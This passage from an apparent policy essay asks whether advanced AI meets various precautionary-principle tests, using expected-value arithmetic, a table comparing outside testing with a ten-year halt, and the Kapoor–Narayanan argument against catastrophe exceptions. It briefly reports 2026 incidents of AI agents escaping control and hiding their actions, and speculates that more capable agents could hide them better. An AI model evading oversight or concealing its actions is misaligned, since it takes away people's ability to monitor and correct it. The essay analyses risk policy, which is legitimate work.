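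Some forecasters expected such warnings to bring protective rules before anything worse happened, which would weaken the case for Wiener's exception. But the forecasters most often expected these smaller events to come from errors in critical infrastructure and from cyberattacks, which might teach people little about a system that resists control.

**Timing.** Thierer wants the harm to be "immediate," and Goklany gives priority to the earlier threat if other things are equal. METR judges that current models pose little catastrophic risk, which suggests the danger is not immediate. A researcher who expects a catastrophe within ten years could reply that governments need most of that time to prepare. Thierer contrasts immediate harms with distant ones, and a danger five or ten years away is not clearly either.

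AI clearly fails only the formulation that requires catastrophe to be "highly probable." Even with rapid progress, the median expert puts the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent over the rest of the century, and nobody has shown that the probability is high.

### A one-in-a-million chance

An extremely low estimate of the risk shows how much the tests differ. Suppose AI has a one-in-a-million chance each year of killing all 8.2 billion people alive. The expected toll is 8,200 deaths a year. At $10 million a life, more than the $6 million Sunstein used in 2006, the expected loss is $82 billion a year. A government that relied on expected value would treat this as a major hazard, worth spending up to that amount to eliminate.

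Under Thierer's strictest version, the expected loss of $82 billion a year is irrelevant, because a one-in-a-million chance is not highly probable and the harm is no more likely this year than in any later one. The result would be the same if the danger were 100 times greater and the expected loss were $8.2 trillion a year.

The experts' forecasts imply much larger sums. Their lowest median forecast is a 0.08 percent chance that at least 820 million people will die by 2030. That comes to at least 656,000 expected deaths, or $6.6 trillion.

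The calculation leaves out a great deal:

- The benefits of AI. These belong on the other side of the account if the precaution would sacrifice them.
- The effect of the precaution. The $82 billion is the value of removing the whole danger, and a measure that removed a tenth of it would be worth $8.2 billion.
- Future generations, who would never exist, and survivors of lesser disasters who might live under permanent AI control.
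- The limits of the price. A value of life based on small risks to individuals makes extinction an $82,000 trillion loss, or almost 700 years of world output at today's level.
- The source of the probability. One in a million is only an assumption, and the answer is no better than that number.

Some of these omissions make the danger look too small and others too large, so their net effect is unpredictable.

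### Outside testing and a long halt

Whether AI qualifies for the exception also depends on what a government would do about it. Outside testing is a cheap precaution. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, for example, describes its pilot assessment of the risk from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. A long halt would be very expensive. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a treaty to keep anyone from prematurely building AI far beyond human ability. More than half of the researchers in a recent survey favored slowing or stopping the most advanced development, according to Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*.

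Suppose outside testing costs $1 billion a year for ten years and removes a tenth of the danger. A ten-year halt removes half the danger, because researchers use the time to find better methods of control, but it gives up $1 trillion a year in benefits. The halt might also delay new medicines. If these would have saved five million lives a year, the delay would result in 50 million more deaths, a loss valued at another $500 trillion. All these figures are invented to illustrate how the breakeven probability changes.

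| | Outside testing | Halt, counting only lost income | Halt, also counting delayed medicines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost over ten years | $10 billion | $10 trillion | $510 trillion |
| Share of the danger removed | 10% | 50% | 50% |
| Breakeven probability if AI would kill everyone | 1 in 820,000 | 1 in 4,100 | 1 in 80 |
| Breakeven probability if AI would kill 10% of people | 1 in 82,000 | 1 in 410 | 1 in 8 |

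A one-in-a-million annual chance of extinction adds up to about one in 100,000 over ten years, which is enough to justify the testing but not the halt.

The experts forecast a far higher chance of a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity by 2100, one in 50 if progress is slow and one in 10 if it is rapid. At either figure, the testing would easily be worth its cost. The halt would be worthwhile if it only reduced incomes, but not if it also delayed the medicines. Whether the halt is worthwhile therefore depends less on which forecast is right than on how many people would die because of the delay.

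A halt could also fail in ways the table doesn't cover. If some countries kept working on AI in secret, or if researchers learned nothing during the ten years, the halt would only postpone the danger. And testing achieves nothing if companies and governments ignore the results.

Narrower restrictions, such as blocking the release of a particular system, fall between these measures. The median expert gave a 50 percent chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would block a release on safety grounds by 2030.

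Sunstein might therefore insist on a demonstrable probability of catastrophe before a long halt but not before testing. His 2024 conditions also favor testing over a halt, because testing preserves nearly all of AI's benefits and a halt gives them up for years. Wiener would have to count any new risks that a halt created. If all five features in Thierer's 2016 table are requirements, even testing that cost almost nothing would not be justified.

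### The case that AI falls outside even the loose versions

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan have made the strongest argument that AI needs no catastrophe exception. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet and argue that people can stay in control of it without drastic policies. They defend most of that position in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), written after that year's incidents.

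They deny that a rogue AI agent is inherently catastrophic. They argue that people who think so assume an endless list of dangers will follow once an agent escapes control. Their alternative is to identify specific risks, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and military AI, and build defenses against each. On this view, "loss of control" is too vague to be a hazard in its own right. Nobody can say how it would kill everyone, so it resembles the imaginary worst cases that Gardiner's and Graham's requirements exclude.

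They also expect AI to develop gradually enough for society to correct mistakes. The incidents became public while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding what they did, and the public reaction was fierce. If that pattern continues, people can learn from each failure and recover, so neither Wiener's exception nor Wildavsky and Weiner's would apply. Sunstein's 2005 maximin rule would not apply either, because the remaining risks would be ordinary ones whose odds people could learn to estimate.

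Advanced AI is harder to exclude under an expected-value formulation, which sets no minimum probability. But a skeptic could put the yearly chance of extinction at one in a billion, which is only 8.2 expected deaths a year, or $82 million at $10 million per death. That amount would pay for some testing but little else.

The argument describes the failures so far well, but it is less convincing about future systems, because more capable agents may be better at hiding their actions. Kapoor and Narayanan also admit that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and that they underestimated how quickly AI could improve in areas such as cybersecurity. They consider controlling more capable agents an unsolved problem that needs urgent investment. Someone could accept all of this and still deny that AI might kill everyone, but these points make a probability of one in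 a billion hard to defend.

### The case that AI falls inside the strict ones

Thierer's versions are the strictest. If advanced AI killed everyone, the harm would meet three of his conditions, because it would be tangible, irreversible and catastrophic. Defenders of extra caution would still have to show that the harm is immediate and, for the version he applies to bans, highly probable.

The argument that the threat from advanced AI is immediate has become much stronger. In September 2026 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano warned of a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" (quoted in Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). Anthropic's warning to investors about accelerating progress also supports this argument.

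METR's finding fits this argument better than it first appears to, because if limited capabilities are the main protection and capabilities are growing fast, the protection is temporary. It would be gone by the time a model could cause a catastrophe. A government that wanted to act before then would have to treat the harm as immediate while current models were still fairly safe.

High probability is harder to show. The best argument is that if governments did nothing, companies would keep competing to build systems more capable than people, although nobody has shown how to control such systems reliably. On that view, losing control is the normal result, and people who expect to keep it should have to explain how. Some experts give very high estimates. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers to warn of the danger, at more than 95 percent, and the AI safety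 researcher Dan Hendrycks at more than 80 percent.

These arguments make a reasonable case that AI meets the standard in the main sentence of Thierer's 2016 book, which doesn't mention probability and supports "at least a light version" of precaution. They don't show that AI meets his "highly probable" standard. Yudkowsky's and Hendrycks's estimates are far above the median expert's, and they are statements of belief, whereas Thierer requires a risk that someone "can" show to be highly probable. Evidence strong enough to persuade most other experts might not arrive until a system had already escaped control.
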